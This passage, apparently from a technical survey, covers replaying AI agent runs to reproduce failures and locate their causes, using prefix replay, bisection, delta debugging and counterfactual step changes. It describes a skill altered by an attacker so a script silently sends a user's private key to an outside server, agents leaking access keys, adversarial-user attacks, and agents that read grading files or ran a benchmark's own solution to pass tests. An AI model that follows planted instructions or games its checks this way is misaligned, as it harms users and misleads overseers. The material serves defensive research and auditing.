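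The local models' decisions had more chances to vary because each case was run eight times, but Qwen's were still the most consistent. Running locally doesn't explain this alone, since GPT-OSS also ran locally with the same settings and changed its decision on 14% of compliance cases. The study did not investigate the cause.

A change in the sequence of tool calls may or may not matter. In the compliance task, Sonnet used the same set of tools across all three runs of every case, so its sequences differed only in order or repetition. In data repair, the set of tools also changed in 44% of cases, so some runs consulted a source or attempted an action that others did not.

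Case DQ-001 is the faulty trade record that Sonnet quarantined in all three runs. The record had a negative price, and the runs took two paths:

- One run looked up the details of the fault, checked earlier fixes twice, consulted the reference data and then called the tool that escalates the problem to a human.
- The other two looked up the details, consulted the reference data, checked earlier fixes three times and never called the escalation tool.

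In a real company, only the first path could have alerted a member of staff. The decisions were the same in all three runs, but if the failure under investigation was that nobody heard about the faulty record, it occurred in at least two of them. It may also have occurred in the first run, because the log does not show whether the escalation went through.

The three matching decisions in DQ-001 may include some that the model never made, so it is less certain that the model repeated its decision. When the program running the experiments could not find a valid decision in a data-repair agent's answer, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the saved records do not show when this happened. The model's original answers would show which decisions it made, but the records contain only the extracted decision.

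## Replaying the first part of a run and letting the model continue

Repeating one model call tests only one decision. To find out whether the model would go on to fail, an investigator has to return it to the recorded situation and let it continue, which is called prefix replay. This reproduces failures more often than a full rerun does, but in the largest comparison about a fifth of the replays did not end in the original failure.

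### Returning to a chosen step

That comparison comes from Luan and colleagues, who studied multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles share a task and send one another messages. Their replay tool, SymTrace, stores every model and tool request with its reply, the order of events, and a graph of which events depended on which. It needs the order as well as the graph because agents working in parallel could have acted in several orders that fit the graph.

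To replay a run, the investigator chooses a target step, and SymTrace restarts the real multi-agent software with the same task, starting state and configuration. SymTrace returns the stored replies under its strict matching rule until the run reaches the target step. It then sends that step's request to the live model, adding an instruction if the investigator is testing a repair, and runs everything afterwards live.

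The software rebuilds its own memory during the replay because it processes the same replies from the same starting state. But the stored replies do not recreate changes outside the software. If an agent created a forum post before the target step, and the site has since been reset, a live model that tries to edit the post will fail because the post no longer exists, a problem the original run did not have. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the investigator has to restore such state separately. They did not exclude failures that depended on it, and 70 of their 200 tasks required the agents to change something on a website.

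Studies of coding agents usually avoid this problem by using action replay for the prefix. The model also needs the right number of remaining steps. Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps left from the original run's limit of 100, and 31% of their 15,576 continuations ran out. Restoring the full limit would instead have tested whether the agent could recover with extra steps.

### The recorded failures

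Luan and colleagues ran 200 tasks once on each of three multi-agent systems. Of these tasks, 167 came from WebArena-Verified Hard, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as online shops, and 33 came from AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research. AG2's agents converse with each other, CrewAI's agents follow a workflow with assigned roles, and Magentic-One has a central agent that plans and delegates. All three systems used DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash model at temperature zero, through a hosted service.

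Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. The SymFail dataset contains these failures with human annotations. Three annotators independently marked the earliest step at which an agent could have acted on the error, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final choice.

A failure rate of 89% is high, and some of the failures had little to do with the model. In two of the four examples that Luan and colleagues print, the task set-up contained a placeholder instead of a shopping site's address. One agent had to find the total refund for some cancelled orders. Its requests failed, and it answered 58.99 when the correct figure was 406.53. The other made up prices for "Product A" and "Product B" while noting that it still needed to open the shop's administration page. Failures of this kind should recur easily under any method, because the site would still be unreachable. If they are common among the 462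 WebArena failures, the reproduction rates are weaker evidence of how consistently the model behaves.

### How often the failures recurred

Luan and colleagues replayed each failure three times, letting the model continue from the step the annotators had marked. They also reran each task three times from the beginning. The language-model judges did not know which method had produced each run.

The study reports the results as rep_k, the share of k-run subsets in which every run reproduces the failure. If there are N failures, and r_i of the three runs reproduce failure i, this is

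rep_k = (1/N) Σ_i C(r_i, k) / C(3, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. A failure that recurs in two of its three runs contributes 2/3 to the average for rep_1, 1/3 for rep_2 and nothing for rep_3. So rep_1 is the share of all runs that reproduce the failure, and rep_3 is the share of failures that recur all three times.

| Measure | Full rerun | Prefix replay |
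|---|---|---|
| One run reproduces the failure (rep_1) | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| All three runs reproduce it (rep_3) | 41.42% | 52.43% |

If every failure had the same 80.78% chance of recurring in a replay, 52.7% (0.8078³) would recur all three times. The observed figure is almost the same, so the replays without a recurrence don't seem to come from a small group of failures that never recur. If a failure doesn't recur in one replay, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't be reproduced. For full reruns, the same calculation gives 31.4%, well below the observed 41.42%, which suggests that some failures recur in nearly every rerun and others only occasionally.

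The replays started at a failure that people had already located, whereas an investigator with only the log would first have to find that step.

### Why an exact history was not enough

The recorded history matched the original in every replay, but it was usually very short. Luan and colleagues measure its length in nodes, where a node is one event such as an agent's action or a tool's result. In 381 of the 536 failures, the replay reused only two or three nodes before the model continued live, and nearly half of all attempts reused exactly two. In the example with the made-up product prices, the marked failure was the agent's first action, so the replay could hold almost none of the agent's behaviour fixed.

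The advantage over full reruns was larger when the replay could reuse more of the recorded run. The gains below are in percentage points. Luan and colleagues report the first count, and the other two are calculated from their percentages.

| Nodes reused | Failures | Gain for one run | Gain for all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 381 | 9.80 | 6.82 |
| 4–8 | 107 | 17.76 | 18.69 |
| 9 or more | 48 | 25.69 | 27.08 |

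This pattern makes sense because a longer prefix removes more chances for the run to take another path. However, the three groups contain different failures, so prefix length may not be the only cause. The last row also contains few failures, so its gain of 27.08 points represents 13 more failures that recurred all three times.

A replay can also miss a failure because the model generates the target step again, and a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature zero. In three replays of one AG2 task with identical histories, the model gave three different unsupported answers without first calling a tool. Luan and colleagues did not count these as reproductions because the specific mistakes differed. A developer who only wants to know whether the system answers without evidence would probably count all three. Websites can also respond differently during a replay. In one case, Wikipedia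 refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

Errors by the judges explain a smaller part. From their audit, Luan and colleagues estimate that 3.30% of judgements were wrong, in every case because the judge missed a reproduction, and that another 3.67% were uncertain. If the errors affected both methods equally, the true reproduction rate for replays would be about 84%, or 88% if every uncertain case was also a missed reproduction.

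Continuations can be much more stable in simpler environments. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) describes experiments in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where an agent acts in a simulated world through text. The experimenters returned the agent to a chosen step, kept the replay only if every step matched the original, and compared the results of continuing, intervening and quitting. Most of these results came from a single run of each option. When they repeated runs five times at 72 points in each environment, the best option changed at only 4.2% and 8.3% of the points, mostly where the options were nearly tied. This is an easier test than Luan and colleagues', since a run can change a lot without changing which option is best.

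### A successful rerun is weak evidence of a fix

Developers often test a fix by running the task again. Suppose the coding agent leaks its key in 40% of runs, and a developer adds an instruction that has no effect. The next run will still be clean 60% of the time. If the developer allows up to three tries and stops at the first clean one, the useless instruction will appear to work 94% of the time.

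Luan and colleagues measured the same instability in 54 successful runs by running each task three more times with the same configuration. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Selecting runs by their outcome picks out some that succeeded or failed by chance, so some failed runs will succeed when rerun without any repair.

They then tried three methods on each of the 536 failures, with up to three full attempts per method. Plain reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures. Self-reflection, which showed the system its failed answer and asked it to think about what might be wrong, repaired 4.29%. The third method added fixed advice to check assumptions and evidence, and repaired 3.73%. Neither feedback method differed from plain reruns by a statistically significant amount within any of the three systems. The results give no reason to think the feedback helped,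 and they don't establish whether it did harm.

The checker can accept an answer even when the system has not overcome the original problem. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved did not contain the weather observations. A plain rerun also lacked them, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted this. With each of the two feedback methods, the system answered that it could not determine the rate, and the checker rejected that answer.

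The 6.90% repair rate may understate how often plain reruns can succeed, because the study counts attempts that ended in software errors as failed repairs. The 499 failures that plain reruns never repaired should have used all three attempts each, or 1,497 in total, but Luan and colleagues count only 1,021 API calls for the whole condition. Either the count missed some calls, or some attempts ended before they reached the model.

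Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The study used small models that write short Python functions, and allowed up to eight retries when a function failed its tests. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rates on 378 tasks were:

| What the model received | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 56.6% |
| Retries with the original prompt | 74.9% |
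| Retries with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% |
| Retries with the failed program and its test results | 68.8% |

Giving models test results seems to add 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with asking again the same number of times. Verma attributes this loss to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program often returned nearly the same one. The loss shrank as models became more capable and was no longer statistically significant at 7 billion parameters, so test results may not harm today's much larger models. A comparison with plain retries is needed whatever the model's size.

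Restarting a task can also be more likely to succeed than continuing the original run. Shen and colleagues took 30 failed coding runs and identified a point in each where restarting looked better than continuing. They restarted each task eight times, allowing only as many steps as the original run had left. Of these restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing from the same points. Nothing had been repaired, but the restarts discarded whatever had gone wrong in the first few steps.

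### One guided attempt

Luan and colleagues also tested a more targeted repair. Fixed rules check each step for signs of trouble, such as a repeated action or an error that the agent ignored, and a language model confirms or rejects these signs. SymTrace replays the run up to the first step whose combined score reaches a threshold. It then adds an instruction to the live request to reconsider, along with the type of problem and the evidence for it.

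This method repaired 108 of the 536 failures (20.15%) with one attempt at each. It beat plain reruns on all three systems even though the reruns had three attempts, so extra attempts can't explain its lead. Simply resuming partway through can't explain it either, because resuming from a random step repaired only 3.73% of failures and resuming from the last step repaired 1.31%.

The experiment does not show whether the choice of step or the wording of the instruction made the difference, because the random and last steps came with a generic request to check the requirements and correct any issue instead of a specific instruction. Separating the two effects would require two more conditions, the generic request at the chosen step and a specific instruction at a random step. Continuing from the chosen step with no instruction would also help, as a baseline. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes such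 a baseline for coding agents, in which continuations from one saved state receive a diagnostic note, a higher temperature or no change. Placebo-controlled interventions extend this idea.

The 108 repairs also depend on the same kind of automatic checker that accepted the unsupported answer about Chicago, so some may be lucky guesses. Even a genuine repair would not identify a single cause, because *DoVer* reports that several interventions can each repair the same failed task.

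### Judging a new model by an old model's run

In the replays described so far, the same model continues the run. Teams also use recorded runs to decide whether to switch models, and *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a mock replay for this purpose. Some evaluations of routers, programs that choose which model handles each request, instead look up the answers each model gave in earlier runs.

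Both approaches become unreliable once the new model would have chosen a different action, because they then test the model in a situation its own actions would not have produced.

In *The Replay Gap*, Ashritha Gonuguntla measured how soon this happens. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One model attempted a task alone, with a limit of 50 steps. Gonuguntla then returned to points 30% and 70% of the way through its run, rebuilt the files by executing the recorded commands, and gave the recorded messages to a live model. The other model took over in one branch, while the original model continued in a control branch to show how much the run would vary without a switch.

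The study compared 717 branches with the original runs. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded actions that the live model repeated exactly before it first deviated.

| Switch | Point of the switch | Original model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
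| Large to small | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the first action differed in about three-quarters of the branches. In the controls, it differed in 35% of branches for the small model and 6% for the large one. Because the small model often departed from its own record, all of the difference after a switch would seem to come from the switch if there were no controls. The two models also used different methods of numerical compression, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

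The measure is strict because it compares the exact text of commands and treats everything after the first difference as a mismatch. Even listing the same files with a slightly different command would count as a difference. The 3.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 96.8% of the recorded situations were misleading in any important way.

Gonuguntla also tested predictions about the final result. The predictor assumed each run would end the same way as the new model's own earlier run on the same task. It was right in 97% to 100% of cases, which is unimpressive because nearly every run failed. It missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two successes that did not occur. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases. The patches (the proposed code changes) were also very different from the predicted ones, with an average similarity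 of 0.00 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical text. Even predicting a model's patch from its own earlier run gave only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

There is little evidence about how switching models affects task success. Switching changed the outcome in five branches, which came from only three tasks, while none of the 359 control branches changed. The models solved at most 3% of tasks before any switch, so few successes could turn into failures. More capable models would provide a better test, though their results could be more or less predictable than these.

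Statistical reweighting could keep old logs usable by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new model would have been likely to produce. Each step has a ratio, the new model's probability of the recorded action divided by the old model's, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If the ratio were 0.8 at each of 50 steps, the weight would be 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. A few runs would then dominate the estimate, and actions that the old model never took would be missing. Gonuguntla expects this to be a serious problem for long agent runs and suggests using live branches to check any such method.

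## Finding the first sensitive read or risky step

An investigator can search the run for where a failure began by using a step predicate, a yes-or-no test of each step or the state after it. Let P(k) be 1 if the answer after step k is yes and 0 if it is no. The investigator wants the smallest k for which P(k) = 1. For the coding agent that published an access key, a useful predicate is whether the agent, or a program it started, has opened the credentials file. The smallest k is then the first sensitive read, which was step 4 in the example, although the shortened log does not show this.

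### When the log is enough

Some predicates depend only on what the harness recorded. To find when the agent first posted to a public page, an investigator can read the tool calls in order until the first such post, at step 8. A replay would add nothing and might publish the report again. An investigator can also use the log alone to check predicates that require judgement. The method in *AgentForesight* (2026) gives an auditing model the run one step at a time and takes the step at which the model first raises an alarm.

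Replay helps when the log lacks the facts needed to evaluate the predicate. A command may have done things it did not print, the harness may have truncated the output, or nobody may have measured the right thing. The leaked key case has all three problems. Action replay cannot recover the missing measurements, but it lets the investigator make new ones by tracing file access, planting recognisable dummy data or checking the state after each step.

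*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows that one logged command can hide a sensitive read and a network connection. AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. In one example, an attacker has altered a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can use, to tell the agent to run `sync_cache.sh`. The trajectory contains a single, successful tool call. The system calls show that the script started `curl`, a common data-transfer program, which opened the user's private key and connected to an outside server. The script then did the work the task required, so the result looked normal.

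The same study ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests. In six of these, all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent had read the files used to grade its work in at least one run, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution. Checking only whether a run passed can therefore miss a read that matters. The results don't show how often checking the trajectory would miss one too, because an agent may have opened some of the grading files with an ordinary logged command.

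*Agent-Warden* (2026) compares tracing inside the operating system with logs more directly, but in a single controlled scenario. One program passed data to another through a file, and the tracing reconstructed a chain of events missing from the application's own trace. The tracing slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

Both systems monitor live runs. A developer who installs a monitor before the run may not need a replay to find the first sensitive read. Someone investigating afterward can run the monitor during an action replay, but the result applies to the original run only if the commands behaved the same way both times.

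File tracing also does not show where a file's contents went. Taint tracking can show this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as following data from its source, through each transformation, to the place where a program uses it. A simple version puts a unique dummy value in the file. Bühler and colleagues describe an earlier tool, SkillDetonate, that gives the agent placeholders instead of the contents of sensitive files and reports a leak if data derived from a placeholder goes to an untrusted server.

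### Bisecting the eight-step run

Once the statement "the credentials file has been opened" becomes true, it stays true. In the example, P is 0 for the first three steps and 1 from step 4 onwards. The investigator can therefore find the change by bisection, halving the range of possible steps with each test.

Each test starts from a fresh copy of the original environment, with a dummy key in the credentials file. A monitor reports at the end whether anything opened the file.

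| Steps replayed | Has anything opened the file? | Where the first read must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Step 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 to 2 | No | Step 3 or 4 |
| 1 to 3 | No | Step 4 |

Bisection needs about log₂ n tests, rounded up, for a run of n steps, so a run of 100 steps needs seven and a run of 1,000 needs ten. It reduces the number of tests but not necessarily the execution time. The three replays in the table execute nine steps in total, while a single replay that checked the file after every step would find the answer after four steps and four checks. If the monitor records the time of each access, one replay of the whole run is enough. Bisection is most useful when each check is slow, such as a search of an entire disk, or would disturb later steps.

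The method assumes that replaying the full run opens the file. If the replayed commands never opened it, the investigator would test the first four, six and seven steps, get "no" each time, and wrongly blame step 8. The investigator could catch this mistake by replaying all eight steps. The example doesn't need this extra test because replaying the first four steps already gave a "yes".

The search can also go wrong by chance. Suppose the diagnostic script opened the credentials file in only 80% of runs. The first test would miss the read 20% of the time, and the search would wrongly move on to steps 5 to 8. Replaying each prefix three times, and counting the read as found if it occurs in any replay, would reduce the chance of this first error to 0.8%.

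### Conditions that can reverse

Bisection can fail if the predicate goes from true back to false. For example, an agent might copy a credentials file into the project folder at step 2, delete the copy at step 4 and make another at step 7.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy exists now | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy has existed at some point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

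With the predicate in the first row, the investigator would get "no" at step 4, "no" at step 6 and "yes" at step 7, and would miss the first copy. The predicate in the second row never changes from "yes" back to "no", so bisection correctly finds step 2. But the investigator can't evaluate it by looking at the folder after step 4, because the copy is gone by then. The replay needs a monitor that records file creation as it happens, which would also catch a file that a single command creates and deletes.

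An agent's permission to act can also be gained or lost during a run. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which simulated users, some of them adversarial, talk to a tool-using agent over many turns. In one of its attacks, a manager's approval to share a confidential file lapses during the conversation, before the agent shares the file. The investigator must check whether the approval was valid at the time of sharing. An investigator who checks only the final state could fault a share that was approved when it happened, or excuse one that was approved only afterwards.

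BLINDSPOT stores evidence for every step, including the tool's result, the changes to the environment state, and hashes of that state before and after the step. To verify a run, the benchmark replays it and compares the resulting chain of hashes with the recorded one. Fixed rules then test whether the state or an action broke a policy, and language-model judges answer only the questions that the rules leave open. To establish that an agent shared a report, for example, the rules check for an executed sharing call and a change in who can access the file, rather than accepting the agent's claim as proof.

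Checking the hashes first matters because, after a mismatch, the predicate would be tested on a state that the original run never reached. Matching hashes show only that the hashed parts of the state are the same. For example, a hash of AppWorld's databases would have missed the cancelled login tokens in Liu and Lu's audit.

### Exposure, reading, acting and harm

Which step in a run counts as "first" can depend on the predicate. The table compares the coding agent's leak, the altered citation skill, and a BLINDSPOT scenario in which a finance analyst asks an agent to work with a confidential report.

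| Event | Coding agent's leak | Altered citation skill | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure to a malicious instruction | None | The agent reads the skill's instructions | The user asks the agent to send the report outside the company |
| First sensitive read | The diagnostic script opens the credentials file at step 4 | The added script opens the private key | The agent reads the report, as the policy allows |
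| First unauthorised act | The agent posts the key at step 8 | The script uploads the private key | The agent shares the report without a valid approval |
| Harm | The key becomes public at step 8 | The outside server receives the key | The outside recipient gains access |

The last three events in the skill example all happen inside one tool call, so only a record of the steps within that call can separate them. In the report example, they may be many turns apart. Asif and colleagues plot the timing of 16 unsafe runs. None became unsafe in the first four turns, half had by turn 11, and the last did at turn 19.

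A permitted read is not a failure in itself. The policy in the BLINDSPOT scenario lets authorised finance staff read the report and forbids only sharing it externally without approval. An investigator who treated the read as the failure would blame the agent for a step it needed to take to write the analyst's summary. If a developer then blocked such reads, the agent could not write that summary.

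Instructions for labelling datasets make similar distinctions. *StepSafe* (2026) requires labels for the earliest action that reveals preparation for an unsafe act, the earliest that is itself unsafe, and the earliest that causes harm. Harmless information gathering does not count as unsafe just because of what the agent does later. For the leaked key, step 7 would probably be the preparation, because the key is then in the report but not yet public, and step 8 would be both the unsafe act and the harm.

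*DreamGuard* (2026) similarly requires a concrete hazard, not just an action that looks sensitive. If the log is too unclear to locate the hazard, the run keeps its overall label but is left out of the timing measures. This avoids guessing where the hazard begins, but the timing results then describe only runs where that point is clear.

Other labelling schemes mark different events, so their results are not interchangeable. *OpenClawBench* (2026) marks where the process first became unreliable, which may be several steps before any visible symptom. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that AgentDoG, a monitoring tool that uses a trained model to diagnose unsafe actions, labels a run safe if the agent met a malicious instruction and resisted it. That is reasonable, but researchers cannot tell from the label alone whether the agent was ever exposed to such an instruction.

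### Runs with no visible exposure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to find where agents were first exposed to malicious text in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on paired benign and adversarial tasks. They wanted to know whether such text is more likely to cause unsafe actions when it arrives in a service's response or in local material, which included workspace documents, the agent's stored memory, and descriptions of tools and skills. For each attack run, they searched the transcript for the earliest message containing the planted text or a fragment of it.

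| | Service responses | Combined local class |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Runs where the search found the first exposure | 13,048 (96.65%) | 1,705 (69.31%) |
| Unsafe actions when the search found the exposure | 58.47% | 65.81% |
| Unsafe actions when it did not | 40.0% | 35.4% |
| Unsafe actions in all attack runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |

The last row, calculated from their counts, shows why the missing exposures matter. Local material seems about seven percentage points more dangerous among runs with a located exposure, but across all attack runs the difference almost disappears and slightly reverses. Excluding runs without a located exposure makes sense if the agent never saw the planted text. But the agent still took the unsafe action in more than a third of them, so the search probably missed many real exposures.

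Part of the gap in recovery also comes from the search rule. For service responses, text from anywhere in the altered field counted as a match, including harmless text the attacker had not changed, while for local material only the changed passages counted. Before calculating any outcomes, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had decided that the search must find at least 70% of exposures in each class. The local class fell short by 17 runs, so they drew no conclusion about which source is more dangerous.

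They searched the transcripts of these runs but did not replay them. An action replay that traced access to the planted files might find some exposures that the search missed, such as when a script read the file and printed only a summary. The replay would still not prove that the malicious instruction reached the model.

### Removing steps while the failure persists

Bisection keeps every step before the one it finds, including steps that had nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes steps from anywhere in the run, as long as the failure persists, until a small set remains. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced the standard algorithm, ddmin, and Zeller later extended it to trace chains of cause and effect through a program's execution.

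The algorithm splits the steps in half and tests each half separately. If one half still fails, the algorithm discards the other and repeats. If neither half fails, it cuts the steps into smaller pieces and tries leaving out one piece at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining step makes the failure disappear. If the predicate is also monotone, an assumption stated in *SkillReducer* (2026), no smaller part of the result can fail either. Monotone here means that adding steps to a failing set never removes the failure. Agent runs can break this assumption, because a later step may repair earlier damage.

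The result of delta debugging depends on the predicate. If the predicate is that something opens the credentials file, delta debugging reduces the eight-step run to steps 1 to 4, then to steps 3 and 4, then to step 4 alone. This adds to the bisection result by showing that `make diagnose` opens the file even if the agent doesn't read the README or run the tests first.

Suppose the failure is that the old key appears on the stand-in page. Delta debugging keeps steps 7 and 8, which write the report and post it, and discards step 4, where the key came from. The replay writes the report from recorded text, so the key still appears without step 4. Removing recorded actions therefore cannot identify a step that mattered only because the model read its output.

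The test must also require the same failure. *SEDCoT* (2026) warns that a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" ignores the cause, so the algorithm may shrink an input until it triggers a different fault. In its example, a crashing input shrinks to "ab" because those two letters also cause a crash.

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reduction to recorded coding runs. VERSE is a system in which one language model studies another agent's failures to improve that agent's harness. The replay study used about 300 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of software faults reported on GitHub. Each task had one successful and one failed run by an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B.

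Instead of ddmin, a separate language model, called the supervisor, read each run and proposed which steps to keep. The researchers tested each proposal on a failed run as follows:

1. They started a fresh container, an isolated environment with the original version of the project.
2. They executed the kept commands and file edits in order, with live tools.
3. They let the agent continue on its own until it stopped.
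4. They ran the project's tests and accepted the proposal only if the same tests failed as in the original run.

This procedure found a shorter version of 78.9% of the 298 failed runs. The median failed run shrank from 129 steps to 8. Each message counts as a step, so a command and its output count as two. Successful runs shrank more, from a median of 127 steps to 4, and still solved the task.

In one example, the original run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The supervisor first proposed a set of 8 steps and then a set of 12, but each replay failed only 5 of the 14 tests. The researchers rejected both sets and accepted a different set of 12 steps, whose replay failed exactly the same 14 tests as the original run.

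The large reductions are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. In repair tasks of this kind, some tests fail from the start and pass only after a correct repair. A short replay may fail the same tests because the live agent again did not find the repair, not because of the kept steps. In 5 of the 235 accepted sets, the failure appeared without any of the agent's edits. The other 230 contained at least one edit, but that doesn't prove the edit was necessary. A useful control would keep no steps and count how often the agent fails the same tests from the beginning. Because the supervisor did not use ddmin, the accepted sets may also contain steps that a further search would remove.

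Wang and colleagues also compared the supervisor's diagnoses with human annotations of 208 failed runs from CodeTraceBench, which mark the steps on the causal chain to the failure. This tested how well a model can find a faulty step by reading, not whether the shortened runs matched human judgement. The supervisor's first choice was one of the marked steps in 22.6% of runs, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. It was within three steps of a marked one in 39.9% of runs, though a random choice would also do better on that looser measure.

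People can disagree about which steps caused a failure, so a test with known faults is easier to interpret. The researchers inserted single faults into successful runs and gave the supervisor 1,354 of the resulting failures. Its suggestions included the correct type of fault 98.7% of the time, but it suggested about three types on average. It named the exact step in only 36.9% of cases, and that step or one next to it in 57.3%.

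Accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. The supervisor found the exact step for 95.6% of corrupted tool arguments but for none of the duplicated retries. Some misses were minor: when a run had ended too early, the supervisor always named the message right after the faulty one. Still, the steps a model picks out from reading a log are better treated as candidates to test than as answers. Testing whether a step was decisive requires changing it and continuing the run.

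### When the search finds the wrong step

A search for sensitive reads depends on a list of what is sensitive. If an old build log also contains the access key but isn't on the list, the search will miss an earlier read of that log. The list can also be too broad. Suppose the tests at step 3 load the credentials file to connect to a test database, as they should. The search would then stop at step 3, which is the first sensitive read but not the source of the leak. Changing the predicate to "a program has printed the key" would make the search find step 4 instead.

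The same problem affects rules about unsafe actions. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's security rules on one example from each of five types of attack. The agent carried out the malicious instructions in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules detected 14 of those. They raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour. In all four missed runs, a script added a malicious destination for the project's code to the Git settings. The change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and it would cause harm only if the agent later sent code to that destination. No rule covered the change itself, so a search with these rules would find nothing until the agent sent the code.

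Information can also reach the agent by routes that the monitor doesn't record. For its study of repeated runs, AgentSpy recorded the agent's user account and the programs it started. A database server already running under another account could read a secret and pass it to the agent, and that record would show no matching file access. A secret might also be in a program's memory before monitoring starts. Dummy data can reveal some of these routes, but a search for the exact value will miss it if a program encodes it or the model rewords it.

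Finally, the replay may behave differently from the original run. Suppose in another run `make diagnose` failed at step 4 before reading the credentials file, then succeeded when the agent reran it at step 6. If the failure was random, the first attempt might succeed in the replay, and the monitor would put the first read at step 4 instead of step 6. Random tool failures shifted in this way in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored snapshots.

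To guard against this, the investigator can compare the replay's outputs and return codes with the log, up to and including the step the search found. If they differ before that step, the result may apply only to the replay. In the eight-step example, the comparison at step 4 can cover only the few lines of output the harness saved.

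## Changing one step to test whether it caused the failure

The log of the coding agent's run doesn't show which step caused the leak. The first sensitive read came at step 4, when the diagnostic script opened the credentials file, and the model copied the key at step 7. If the model usually leaves keys out of its reports, the run could still have avoided a leak after step 4 and went wrong at step 7. If the model repeats almost anything a script prints, the leak was nearly certain once the agent had run `make diagnose`.

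An investigator can tell these cases apart by changing a step and letting the run continue. If the step was decisive, correcting it should change the outcome. Because continuations are partly random, the test needs several continuations and a control. Much of the published work on this problem relies on reading the log instead.

### Naming the decisive step from the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 126 algorithm-generated and 58 hand-crafted failed runs by multi-agent systems. Annotators read and discussed the logs to mark the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed, but they did not execute the corrections. The best method in the paper found the marked step in about 25% of the algorithm-generated runs and 9% of the hand-crafted ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are mainly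 of historical interest.

*DoVer*, which describes a system for testing suspected causes, reviewed 29 of the hand-crafted cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

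In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) raise a different objection, that a method can score well without reading the log. They tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. The table shows the best of these rules for each group of failed runs.

| Failed runs | Best rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | Last step | 96% |
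| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last step | 88% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last step | 67% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma 27B | Last step | 41% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | Last step | 15% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | First step | 16% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Last step | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Middle step | 5% |

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the range of 67% to 96% as a result for existing benchmarks, but it comes from three groups of runs in Naagarajan and Streif's collection, where the labelling rule tends to pick the last step. Their program looks for the earliest database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. Most of the failures have no such change, because the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human. For these, the rule labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

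Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On 38 confirmed cases, the best rule for picking the step by its position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. Random guesses are right this often because the runs are short. The sample is too small to rank methods, but it supports the claim that the high scores came from the labelling rule.

The shortcut is weaker on Who&When, though it still beats the original paper's best result on the hand-crafted runs. Several later systems clearly do better than position alone, including RAFFLES, which scored 52% on the algorithm-generated runs. So reading a log can help predict which step an annotator would mark.

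The step a judge marks as the mistake may not have changed the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues estimated that chance before and after steps in 47 failed coding runs and called the step with the largest drop decisive. Four judge models read the same runs and gave 188 answers, only seven of which identified the decisive step. In 26 answers, the judge found no mistake in the run. In 107 of the other 162, the estimated chance of success did not fall at the step the judge named. A human annotator who labelled some of the runs did little better, as the estimate did not fall at five of the ten labelled steps tested.

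These estimates are noisy. With 16 continuations before and after a step, the estimates would show no drop about a third of the time even if the true rate fell from 50% to 40%. Also, 43 of the labels were late, coming after the point where the agent had almost no chance of succeeding. Even allowing for both problems, the labels are not a good substitute for running the test.

### Replacing an action and comparing outcomes

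The test adds a replacement and a control to a prefix replay:
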